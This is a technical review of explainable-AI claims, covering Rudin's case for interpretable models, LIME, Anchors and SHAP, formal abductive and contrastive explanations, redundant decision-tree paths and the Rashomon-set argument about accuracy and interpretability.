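# Common claims in explainable AI and which of them survive formal scrutiny

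## What counts as explaining a prediction, and which claims are in dispute?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that aims to explain to people why a trained model made a particular prediction. A model is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. It takes a description of a case and returns a class, such as "will repay" or "will default", or a number. Lenders use models to approve credit, and American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many of the most accurate models are called black boxes because they chain together so many small calculations that nobody can follow them from input to output. A model can also be a black box because the company that sells it keeps the formula secret.

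In a loan application, each entry on the form that the model uses is a *feature*, such as age, income, credit score or the sum requested. An *instance* is one applicant's complete set of values together with the model's answer for that applicant. Much of XAI concerns single instances. A declined applicant wants to know what in the application led the model to decline it, which is a different question from why people in general fail to repay. If a bank's model declined everyone born in March, "because you were born in March" would correctly explain the decision, even though it would not explain why people fail to repay.

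The bank could use an *interpretable model*, one simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree, a short list of if-then rules or a linear formula with a few terms. Or it could keep a complicated model and explain the predictions one by one. Explanation by *feature selection* names a set of features that should account for the prediction. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example from a model of 400 decision trees trained on data from the Lending Club website. The paper's tool explained one prediction of a bad loan with a single condition, that the applicant's FICO score (a common American credit score) was 649 or lower. Explanation by *feature attribution* gives every feature a number. For the same applicant, with invented figures, it might give the credit score 0.4, the size of the loan 0.1 and income −0.05, where a positive number counts towards "bad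 loan".

Many tools of both kinds are *model-agnostic*, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. The same tool can therefore explain a neural network and whatever model later replaces it.

### Four claims and the people who made them

The claim that a simple model explains itself probably has the widest support. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that when a decision can seriously harm people, organisations should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, because interpretable models "provide their own explanations", which are faithful to what the model computes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's rule that nobody should use a black box for such a decision without proving that no interpretable model reaches similar accuracy. People who build tools for explaining black boxes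 agree with Rudin about simple models. For example, Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

Rudin's proposal would have a serious drawback if making a model interpretable always made it less accurate, and many researchers think it does. Lundberg and Lee wrote of a "tension" between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin called the necessary trade-off a myth and criticised a widely used graph from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as models get easier to explain. The graph has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

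The claim that a tool can report a black box's reasons from the outside goes back, in its current form, to LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one instance. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) wrote that LIME explains the predictions of any classifier "in an interpretable and faithful manner". To them, explaining a prediction meant showing, in words or pictures, how the parts of an instance relate to the output. For example, a doctor might see that a model predicted flu, with sneezing and headache counting in favour and the absence of fatigue counting against. They granted that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, so by "faithful" they meant only that it matches the model's behaviour near the instance. Two years later the same three researchers published Anchors, which searches for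 a rule that keeps the prediction the same. They described an anchor informally as a rule under which changes to the other feature values "do not matter". Their next sentence weakens this to a prediction that is "(almost) always the same", and the formal definition requires only a high probability. Much of the later dispute is about the difference between the informal description and the formal definition.

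Lundberg and Lee's tool, SHAP, scores features with the Shapley value, a formula from 1950s game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. They offered the scores as a "unified measure of feature importance" and proved that, among attributions of a certain additive form, only one has three properties they considered desirable. The disputed claim is that the scores rank features by how much they matter to a prediction. A lot of science now relies on this claim. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) quotes other researchers who counted more than 34,000 citations of the SHAP paper by May 2025.

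### From Lipton's challenge to a list of myths

Lipton (2016) objected to this way of talking before SHAP, Anchors or Rudin's essay appeared. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* observed that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the word, and that those who did define it meant different things. It can mean that a person could step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that people understand how the training procedure behaves. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. A decision tree with thousands of branches fails the step-through test, while a compact neural network might do better on it. Lipton therefore denied that linear models, rule systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and asked anyone making a claim about interpretability to define the term first.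 The essay also warns that explanations added after the fact may end up plausible but false if developers tune them to satisfy an audience.

Lipton argued by analyzing concepts, without proving theorems about particular methods. Those theorems came from researchers in automated reasoning, above all Joao Marques-Silva, a computer scientist known for work on SAT solvers (programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false can satisfy a logical formula). An early version of their case uses two fables. In the first, from *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022), two friends, Clive and Bessie, apply to the same bank. The bank declines Clive's application and explains that his age is between 30 and 45 and his income between 50,000 and 70,000. It approves Bessie's application and gives exactly the same reasons, so those two facts cannot be what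 separates approval from refusal. In the second fable, a branch manager buys an interpretable model and finds that its explanations are needlessly long.

In the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) listed the existence of "so-called interpretable models" among common misconceptions. A year later, in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) set out to disprove three myths: that some models are intrinsically interpretable, that model-agnostic tools give correct explanations, and that Shapley values are a sound basis for scoring features. Rudin defends the first of these beliefs. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which Rudin had called a myth, is not on the list.

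*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) later added a fourth misconception to the list, that one can certify a model as robust to small input changes everywhere at once. This claim has more to do with safety testing than with explanation. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) takes a harsher tone and describes proposals to replace complex models with interpretable ones as "largely discredited". Marques-Silva is the leading critic and also develops the rival method, and this judgement assumes a particular standard of what an explanation should be.

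### The logical yardstick

Two groups arrived at that standard independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche proposed it in 2018 for models with two possible outputs, and Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proposed an equivalent definition in 2019 for classifiers in general. Number the features from 1 to $m$. Write $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ for the values in the instance and $\kappa$ for the model, so that the prediction is $\kappa(v)$. A set $X$ of features is a *sufficient set* if holding those features at the instance's values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are:

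$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

Here $x$ ranges over every combination of values that the features can take. The set of all features is always sufficient, so the definition needs a second condition. An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped without losing sufficiency. It answers the question "why this prediction?" and is also called a sufficient reason or a prime-implicant explanation.

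The question "why not some other prediction?" has its own answer. A *contrastive explanation* is a set $Y$ of features whose change can alter the prediction while the rest stay fixed, and from which, again, no feature can be dropped. In symbols, the first half of that is

$$\exists x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq \kappa(v)$$

Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a steady income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Either fact alone guarantees approval, so there are two abductive explanations, {income} and {guarantor}. The approval becomes a refusal only if both are removed, so the only contrastive explanation is {income, guarantor}.

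Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. Every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and every contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones. The first relation holds because a set $X$ is sufficient exactly when changing only the features outside $X$ cannot alter the prediction. That happens exactly when no contrastive explanation lies wholly outside $X$, which means $X$ hits all of them. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets. In the loan example, {income} and {guarantor} are the two minimal sets that hit {income, guarantor}. The idea comes from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

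A feature is *relevant* to an instance if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise. Using contrastive explanations instead gives the same result because of the hitting-set rule.

Marques-Silva applies these definitions to a model small enough to check by hand. It has four features, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 exactly when $x_4 = 1$ and exactly two of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are 1. For the instance (1,1,1,1), the output is 0 because all three of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are 1. Changing one feature at a time gives these results:

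| Input | Feature changed | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | none | 0 |
| (0,1,1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,1,1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1,1,0,1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1,1,1,0) | 4 | 0 |

So {1}, {2} and {3} are contrastive explanations. There are no others, since any larger set that can flip the output already contains one of these. To find an abductive explanation, we can start with all four features fixed and try releasing them one at a time. Feature 1 has to stay fixed because releasing it lets the output change, as the second row of the table shows. The same is true of features 2 and 3. Feature 4 can be released because, when the first three features are 1, the output is 0 for either value of $x_4$. This leaves {1,2,3}, which is the only abductive explanation and the only minimal set that intersects each of {1}, {2} and {3}, so feature 4 is irrelevant.

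The feature is irrelevant to this instance, but not to every instance. At (0,1,1,1) the output is 1, and changing any one of the four features turns it to 0, so the only abductive explanation there contains all four. Relevance in this sense depends on the prediction being explained, so a feature that is relevant for one applicant may be irrelevant for the next.

### What a counterexample settles

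With exact definitions and models this small, a critic can prove that an explanation fails. How much the proof matters depends on the claim it tests. The claim that "Shapley scores always rank relevant features above irrelevant ones" is universal, so one counterexample refutes it and rules out that guarantee, even if the model has only four binary features and is too simple for practical use.

Showing that a tool can go wrong tells us little about how often it does so in practice. Létoffé and colleagues report that there are arbitrarily many models on which exact SHAP scores mislead. That is a stronger result than a single example, but it is not a frequency. There are also arbitrarily many models on which the scores cause no trouble, such as every model that outputs only 0 or 1 and depends on a single feature, provided that all inputs are equally likely. A failure rate has to be measured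 over a specific set of trained models, datasets and instances. Marques-Silva reports such rates for Anchors on models built from boosted decision trees. The share of incorrect explanations was 3.0% on the lending data, 80.5% on a census dataset about income and 99.7% on a dataset named "german". These rates vary so much that it makes little sense to speak of a single failure rate for Anchors. Even a success rate of 100% on the lending data would not establish that the tool is right on the next dataset.

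The other disputed claims have a different logical form. The belief that interpretability *necessarily* reduces accuracy is itself universal, so a single task on which a simple model matches the best complicated one would refute it and support Rudin. It would not show how common such tasks are. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result is a theorem, so no example can refute it if the proof is right. Critics can still dispute whether the three properties in the theorem, or the quantity that the formula divides up, have much to do with importance.

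Each of these verdicts also depends on the criterion, and reasonable people have chosen different ones. The logical definition counts a set of features as insufficient if even one conceivable input breaks the guarantee. Ribeiro and colleagues accept a rule as an anchor if the prediction stays the same for a large enough share of inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution. They call this share the rule's precision, and they set the threshold at 95% in their experiments. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) also measures sufficiency as a probability, which for an anchor equals its precision. A rule that holds for 97% of inputs therefore meets the 95% threshold but fails the logical definition, even though there is no disagreement about what the model does.

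Under a probabilistic standard, adding features to a rule can turn it from one that passes into one that fails. In the four-feature model, if all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the output is 0 on thirteen of them, or 81%. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are held at 1, as in the instance, four inputs remain, and the output is 0 on three of them, or 75%. With a threshold of 80%, the empty rule would pass and the rule fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ would fail. This cannot happen under the logical definition, where adding a feature to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. Marques-Silva lists the problem among the difficulties of probabilistic explanations.

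A more serious complaint about the logical standard is that it treats every combination of values as possible. Some combinations don't occur in real data, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. Suppose that in the four-feature model $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree, because they record the same fact. The output can then be 1 only when both are 1 and $x_3$ is 0. At (1,1,1,1), holding feature 3 at its value is now enough to guarantee an output of 0. The only abductive explanation shrinks from {1,2,3} to {3}, so features 1 and 2 are no longer relevant, even though the model hasn't changed. Marques-Silva acknowledges the objection and notes that later tests of model-agnostic tools gave less negative results on average once the testers took such constraints into account.

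The definitions of key terms in the debate reflect these choices. Marques-Silva equates interpretability with explanations that are short and contain nothing redundant, whereas Rudin meant a model whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what is known about the domain. Létoffé and colleagues call a set of scores misleading when it breaks the rule that a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Feature 4 gives a reason to doubt that this rule is obvious. No contrastive explanation of the output 0 at (1,1,1,1) includes the feature, so the rule requires it to score zero. But across the sixteen inputs, holding $x_4$ at 1 doubles the chance that the model outputs 1, from 3/16 to 3/8, so a person who takes importance to mean average influence would expect feature 4 to have a nonzero score.

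## Is a simple model its own explanation?

Decision trees are the strongest case for this claim, since almost everyone who believes in interpretable models counts small trees among them. To make a prediction, a computer starts at the top of the tree, checks one feature, follows the branch that matches the instance's value, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped develop the standard methods for learning trees, wrote in 2001, "On interpretability, trees rate an A+." Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) quote the remark in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* to show how long people have held this view.

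The checks between the top of the tree and the leaf make up the instance's *path*. For a declined loan application, the path might be "credit score below 650, income below 30,000, no guarantor". The path contains exactly the checks the computer made for this applicant, whereas an outside tool might misreport what the model did. It is also logically sufficient, because anyone else who meets the same conditions ends up at the same leaf, whatever the rest of their form contains. The critics accept all of this but object that a path often contains conditions the prediction doesn't need, in which case it is not an abductive explanation.

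### An optimal tree with redundant paths

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) demonstrated the problem on a published tree. The tree came from OSDT, a program that Xiyang Hu, Rudin and Margo Seltzer introduced in 2019 to find the tree with the best possible balance of accuracy and size. It predicts whether the x player has won a finished game of tic-tac-toe, with 1 for a win. Its five features are each 1 if x holds a particular square: the centre ($x_1$), top left ($x_2$), bottom right ($x_3$), bottom left ($x_4$) and top right ($x_5$).

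Suppose that x holds the two right-hand corners but neither the centre nor the left-hand corners. The input is then (0,0,1,0,1). The tree checks all five squares in numerical order and predicts a win. But features 3 and 5 are enough for that prediction. When both are 1, the tree outputs 1 for all eight combinations of the other three features. Changing feature 3 or feature 5 alone turns the output to 0, so both are needed. The other three features, or 60% of the path, are redundant.

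The same exercise for all eight paths gives these results:

| Tested features equal to 1 | Tested features equal to 0 | Output | Features that suffice | Redundant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| none | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0% |
| 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 1 | 3, 4 | 50% |
| 3, 5 | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 3, 5 | 60% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0 | 1, 4, 5 | 40% |
| 2, 4 | 1 | 1 | 2, 4 | 33% |
| 2, 5 | 1, 4 | 1 | 2, 5 | 50% |
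| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 0 | 1, 4, 5 | 25% |

Six of the eight paths have redundant features, but the other two are short and cover 20 of the 32 possible inputs. Most inputs therefore follow a path with no redundant features.

The reduced paths also make the tree's overall rule easier to see. The tree predicts a win exactly when x holds the centre or two corners on the same side of the board. The tree contains that rule, but a reader would have to piece it together from the eight paths.

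### How to shorten a path

Izza and colleagues shorten a path by freeing its features one at a time. After freeing a feature, the algorithm goes through the tree again. It follows every branch at tests of freed features, but only the branch that agrees with the path at tests of features that are still fixed. If it can reach a leaf with a different prediction, it fixes the feature again. Otherwise, it leaves the feature free permanently.

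In the tic-tac-toe example, freeing the centre makes the leaf for $x_1 = 1$ reachable. That leaf also predicts a win, so feature 1 can be dropped. Freeing the top-left corner as well makes the other half of the tree reachable, but with $x_4 = 0$ and $x_5 = 1$ that half also leads to a win, so feature 2 can be dropped. Freeing the bottom-right corner makes the leaf for $x_1=0, x_2=0, x_3=0$ reachable. That leaf has output 0, so feature 3 has to stay. Feature 4 can be dropped, but feature 5 has to stay because freeing it makes an output of 0 reachable. This leaves features 3 and 5.

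The procedure needs at most one walk through the tree per feature, so it is fast. Izza and colleagues tested it on trees from Interpretable AI, a commercial tool designed to produce readable trees. Learning a tree took 70 seconds on average, and removing the redundancy from all its paths took 0.06 seconds.

For numerical features, the reduced path keeps the ranges from the tree, which are often more informative than the instance's exact values. One of the paper's examples is a published tree that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the path tests all three facts and ends in "yes". The juvenile record is redundant, which a defendant might well want to know, and removing it leaves "two priors and aged 25 or under".

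### How much redundancy there is

A better learning algorithm cannot always remove redundant features from a decision tree's paths. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least one of $m$ conditions, such as having a steady income, a guarantor or a house. Any tree for this rule must check one condition first. If the applicant meets it, the tree can approve the loan at once. If not, the tree must check the remaining $m-1$ conditions in the same way, whatever their order. An applicant who meets only the last condition therefore has a path with all $m$ features. That condition alone guarantees approval, so the path can be $m$ times as long as the explanation. Izza and colleagues proved that this happens in every tree that computes the rule exactly, including the smallest.

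The theorem is about the worst path in the tree. If each condition holds for half of the applicants, independently of the others, half the applicants reach a leaf after one check and a quarter after two. The average path then has less than one redundant feature, however large $m$ is. Long redundant paths become common among approved applicants only when each condition is rare.

Still, few trees are free of redundancy. Izza and colleagues showed that a tree has none only if every path is a minimal sufficient set, and that such trees can represent only a narrow class of functions. Even the rule "approve if the applicant has an income and a guarantor" is outside this class. If the tree checks income first, an applicant with an income but no guarantor is refused after two checks, although the missing guarantor alone is sufficient for refusal. All 24 trees that the paper lists from textbooks and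 surveys have at least one redundant path.

To measure redundancy in practice, the researchers learned trees from 67 public datasets with two programs. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the trees from Interpretable AI had a redundant feature, and 46.9% of those from ITI, an older program. The averages hide large differences between datasets, as this selection from the Interpretable AI results shows:

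| Dataset | Paths in the tree | Paths with redundancy | Share of possible inputs on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 22 | 86% | 89% |
| lending | 23 | 73% | 80% |
| german | 13 | 38% | 10% |
| compas | 39 | 17% | 8% |
| letter | 64 | 1% | 0% |
| pendigits | 61 | 0% | 0% |

The last two datasets are for recognising handwritten or printed characters and have many classes. Neighbouring leaves in their trees probably predict different characters most of the time, which would mean few checks are redundant.

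Izza and colleagues conclude that redundancy is ubiquitous and that trees need explaining, but their averages support a milder conclusion for shallow trees. In the trees from Interpretable AI, which had at most six levels, redundant paths covered 20.1% of the possible inputs on average, so for about four-fifths of inputs the path was already as short as it could be. For ITI, the average was 37.7%. These figures count every combination of feature values equally, including ones that no real applicant has, so they don't measure how many people would receive a redundant explanation.

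The case against using a path as an explanation is much stronger for deep trees. On a thyroid dataset, ITI produced a tree with 48 levels, and one path of length 40 could be reduced to five or six features. Hardly anyone would call that tree simple, but people often describe decision trees as interpretable without mentioning their size.

### When the rule that fires is not enough

A tree's path is at least always sufficient. In a *decision list*, another standard example of an interpretable model, the obvious explanation may not even be that. A decision list is a series of if-then rules that a computer tries in order. The first rule whose conditions hold "fires" and gives the prediction. Marques-Silva discusses this list with six binary features:

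1. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$, output 1.
2. Otherwise, if $x_2 = x_4 = x_6 = 1$, output 0.
3. Otherwise, if $x_1 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$, output 1.
4. Otherwise, if $x_4 = x_6 = 1$, output 0.
5. Otherwise, if $x_1 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$, output 1.
6. Otherwise, if $x_6 = 1$, output 0.
7. Otherwise, output 1.

For the input (0,1,0,1,0,1), rule 1 does not fire and rule 2 does, so the output is 0. The conditions of rule 2, that $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_6$ are all 1, are not sufficient to explain this output, because an input that meets them still gets the output 1 if $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both 1 and rule 1 fires first. A sufficient explanation must also include either $x_1 = 0$ or $x_3 = 0$, to rule out rule 1.

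If we include $x_3 = 0$, we don't need feature 2. With $x_3 = 0$ and $x_4 = x_6 = 1$, rules 1 and 3 cannot fire, and either rule 2 or rule 4 gives the output 0, so {3,4,6} is an abductive explanation. If we include $x_1 = 0$ instead, we need feature 2, because without it rule 3 might fire, and the explanation is {1,2,4,6}. Someone who read only rule 2 would miss the need for $x_1 = 0$ or $x_3 = 0$, and might also report feature 2 when it isn't needed.

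*Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) counts decision lists among the most explainable models, but notes that explaining one requires accounting for the order of its rules. The further down the list a rule is, the more of the preceding rules an explanation has to exclude.

Rules that never overlap avoid the problem, since their order makes no difference. Turning each path of a tree into a rule produces such rules, but it brings back the tree's redundancy. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives such a list for a function that outputs 1 when $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ or $x_3 = x_4 = 1$. One of its rules requires $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, $x_3 = 1$ and $x_4 = 1$, although the last two conditions are enough for the output to be 1.

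### Different trees for the same function

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers who favour interpretable models, including Rudin, cites the finding about redundant paths and accepts it. The paper adds another problem, that trees with different structures can compute exactly the same function. It calls such trees *predictively equivalent*. For example, a tree that requires both an income and a guarantor can check either feature first. The two possible trees both refuse an applicant with neither, but one path contains only the missing income and the other only the missing guarantor. A learning program typically returns one of the trees, and its choice is arbitrary.

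This weakens the strongest argument for the path. The path records what the computer did, but the computer could have followed different steps and reached the same decision for every possible applicant. If the applicant wants to know how the bank's policy treats people, the order of the checks is an arbitrary detail of the software.

The order in which a tree tests features also affects Gini importance, a common way of scoring features by how well they separate the classes at the point where the tree tests them. McTavish and colleagues calculated it for the rule "both features must be 1", with each feature equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two features play the same role in the rule, yet whichever one the tree tests second gets twice the score of the other.

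Equivalent trees are common. For four datasets, the researchers listed every tree with at most three levels whose score, which combines error and size, was close to the best possible (a Rashomon set). On the COMPAS data about rearrest, the set contained an average of 12,785 trees but only 2,135 different functions. On a dataset about shopping coupons, 666 trees represented 55 functions.

To remedy this, McTavish and colleagues replace the tree with a logical formula for each output. They join all the paths that lead to that output with "or", then simplify the result with the Quine–McCluskey method, a 1950s procedure for finding the shortest formula of this kind. In the tic-tac-toe tree, the formula for a win has five alternatives: the centre and the four pairs of corners that share a side. The explanation of a prediction is any alternative that the instance satisfies, and they proved that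 it never contains a redundant feature. The formula can also classify cases in which a missing value blocks the path down the tree. When half of all values were deleted at random, it classified 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path did.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev replied in September 2025 that this procedure can be extremely slow and that nobody has guaranteed its correctness. They proved the point about speed by constructing trees with $2r+1$ features and $6r+3$ nodes in which a single instance has at least $2^r$ abductive explanations. Every feature of the instance has the value 1, and the prediction stays the same as long as one particular feature and at least one feature from each of $r$ pairs stay at 1. Each way of choosing one feature per pair gives a different explanation, and the Quine–McCluskey method has to generate all of them before it can pick the shortest formula.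 The software that McTavish and colleagues used took 46 minutes on a tree with 39 nodes, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev stopped it after more than 41 hours on a tree with 45 nodes.

The complaint about correctness depends on how the software behaves. Some functions have several shortest formulas, and if the software picked different ones for two equivalent trees, it would report that the trees are different. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev grant that this cannot happen if the software sorts its inputs and always makes the same choice when rerun. McTavish and colleagues require both, and say they checked by examining and testing the software's code. The two groups still disagree about whether ordinary software can formally guarantee repeatable behaviour. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev do not report a case in which the procedure gave a wrong answer.

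Their alternative compares two trees directly, without the formula. It pairs each path of the first tree with each path of the second that has a different prediction, and checks whether one input could satisfy both sets of conditions. The trees disagree on any such input, and they are equivalent if no pair allows one. The number of pairs grows only with the product of the two trees' sizes. On trees with 1,203 nodes, the comparison took 3.7 seconds and finding one explanation took 1.7 seconds.

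This method is clearly better for large trees. It makes less difference to the results McTavish and colleagues reported, because a binary tree with three levels can test at most seven features, which the older method can handle. Both groups now agree that a path can contain redundant conditions and that a computer should remove them before anyone treats the path as a reason.

### What simple models make easier

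The speed of these algorithms is an argument for simple models. Izza and colleagues conclude that calling trees interpretable is justified because a computer can quickly find rigorous explanations for them, even though the trees' paths are often too long.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) had already turned this idea into a formal comparison in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They took several questions that a person might ask about a prediction and worked out how hard each is to answer for different types of model with binary features. Their results for three of the questions are as follows:

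| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | easy | easy | hard |
| How few features must change to alter the prediction? | easy | easy | hard |
| How small can a sufficient set be? | hard | easy | harder still |

"Easy" means the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means the question belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

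The first two questions are easy to answer for trees because a computer can check each leaf to see whether an altered input could reach it. A neural network has no comparable list of leaves. Finding the smallest sufficient set of features is hard even for a tree, so the procedure of Izza and colleagues guarantees only that no remaining feature can be removed without making the set insufficient. A smaller sufficient set may still exist.

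A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. To find the smallest sufficient set, meaning the fewest features whose values guarantee the prediction, we calculate how far each feature could move the total towards the other class if it were free to change. We then free the features one by one, starting with the one that could move the total least and stopping before the total could cross the threshold. The features still fixed are the smallest sufficient set. The calculation is simple, but the weights can mislead readers about which features carry information.

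These results concern single predictions. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, asked which features are enough to determine the output for every possible input, and found that the order of difficulty changes. For a linear classifier, the smallest such set is harder to find than the smallest sufficient set for one instance, while for decision trees and neural networks it is easier. A set that works for every input has to include every feature that ever makes a difference. In a tree, one can check this by comparing leaves. In a linear classifier, a feature with a small weight matters only if some combination of the other features brings the total very close to the threshold, and the number of combinations to search may be enormous. It therefore makes little sense to rank these models by interpretability without saying whether the goal is to explain one prediction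 or all of them.

The models that are easy to explain are also not always the ones usually called interpretable. Decision lists are hard to explain in the worst case, even though they look simple. A list can contain any number of overlapping rules with output 1, followed by "otherwise 0". Checking whether such a list always outputs 1 is the same as checking whether a logical formula is always true, which is a standard hard problem.

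Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list several types of model for which a computer can find an abductive explanation quickly. One is the monotonic classifier, in which raising a feature's value can only move the prediction in one direction. To test whether a set of features is sufficient for a prediction, the computer sets all the other features to their lowest values and then to their highest. If the prediction is the same both times, it is the same for every combination of values in between. This works even if nobody can read the model's formula, as long as the model is monotonic.

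### Does redundancy matter to a reader?

Redundancy does not make an explanation incorrect, as Marques-Silva concedes, so a defender of simple models could accept all of these proofs and still call the explanations true. But Marques-Silva gives two reasons to care about redundancy. Extra conditions may draw attention to features that the prediction does not need, and people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Izza and colleagues give the example of a doctor who might lose sight of the symptoms crucial to a diagnosis.

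Marques-Silva also argues that if redundancy were acceptable, one could just as well report every feature as the explanation. This argument is less convincing, because a path with four conditions, three of them necessary, is much more useful than a list of fifty features, and no path in a tree with six levels can have more than six conditions. Izza and colleagues explicitly conclude that trees are not interpretable if interpretability means that explanations are succinct. Rudin defines an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone, which does not require every path to be minimal. A person checking a tree for mistakes may even prefer the full path, because it shows which branch the computer took and where a wrong value could have changed the route.

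Both of Marques-Silva's reasons are predictions about how people read explanations, and counting features cannot test them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested the broader belief that simple, visible models help people. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, then ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every condition, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what participants saw rather than from the quality of the advice.

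For each new apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict. They then saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers could therefore measure separately how well people anticipated the model and how closely they followed it. The model made large mistakes on some unusual apartments, such as a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which it priced much too high. A participant who noticed the mistake should have moved away from the model's figure.

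People who saw the formula with two features were best at anticipating the model's predictions, as supporters of simple models would expect. But the researchers did not find that these participants followed the predictions more closely. Participants who could see a formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes than those who saw only its output. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded people who saw a formula, so they paid less attention to what was odd about the apartment.

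The result undermines the common assumption that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. It does not show that black boxes are safer in general, since the participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and a doctor or a judge with time to study a model might use the formula differently. The experiments also did not compare full tree paths with reduced ones. Marques-Silva's argument predicts that irrelevant detail will overload people, but the detail that seemed to distract these participants was the model's own formula. Removing redundant conditions would not have helped, because the model used every term.

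## Must accuracy be given up for an interpretable model?

A bank that wants a simple model still has to ask how much accuracy it would lose. In a 2001 essay, Leo Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. DARPA's chart, which Rudin criticised, presents the same view as a smooth curve. Even the order of the models on such charts is debatable. Earlier rankings rested largely on theoretical assumptions, so *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* tested five common algorithms in a user study with four datasets.

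If the interpretable models are a subset of a larger class, the best model in the whole class is at least as accurate as the best interpretable one, so requiring interpretability cannot raise the best accuracy possible in principle. Rudin replies that nobody has shown that this requirement must lower accuracy, and that on many problems the loss is zero or too small to matter. An older finding by David Hand, cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), supports her. On a standard collection of datasets, simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones, though the remaining few per cent may matter a great deal to a hospital.

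### Why a simple model might be among the best

Breiman's essay also contains the idea behind the main formal argument for Rudin's position. Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) asked when a set of good models like this must include a simple one.

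Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of models under consideration, $\hat L(f)$ the error of model $f$ on the training data, and $\hat f$ the model with the lowest training error. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is within a tolerance $\theta$ of the lowest:

$$\hat R(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \}$$

If the best model is wrong on 20% of cases and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains all models that are wrong on at most 21%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

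Suppose the class has 100,000 models and a Rashomon ratio of 1%, and that 526 of the models, chosen at random, are the simple ones. Each has a 99% chance of being outside the Rashomon set, so the chance that none is in it is about $0.99^{526}$, or 0.5%. The simple models therefore almost certainly include a good one. Reaching the same 0.5% would take 104 simple models if the ratio were 5%, and 5,156 if it were 0.1%.

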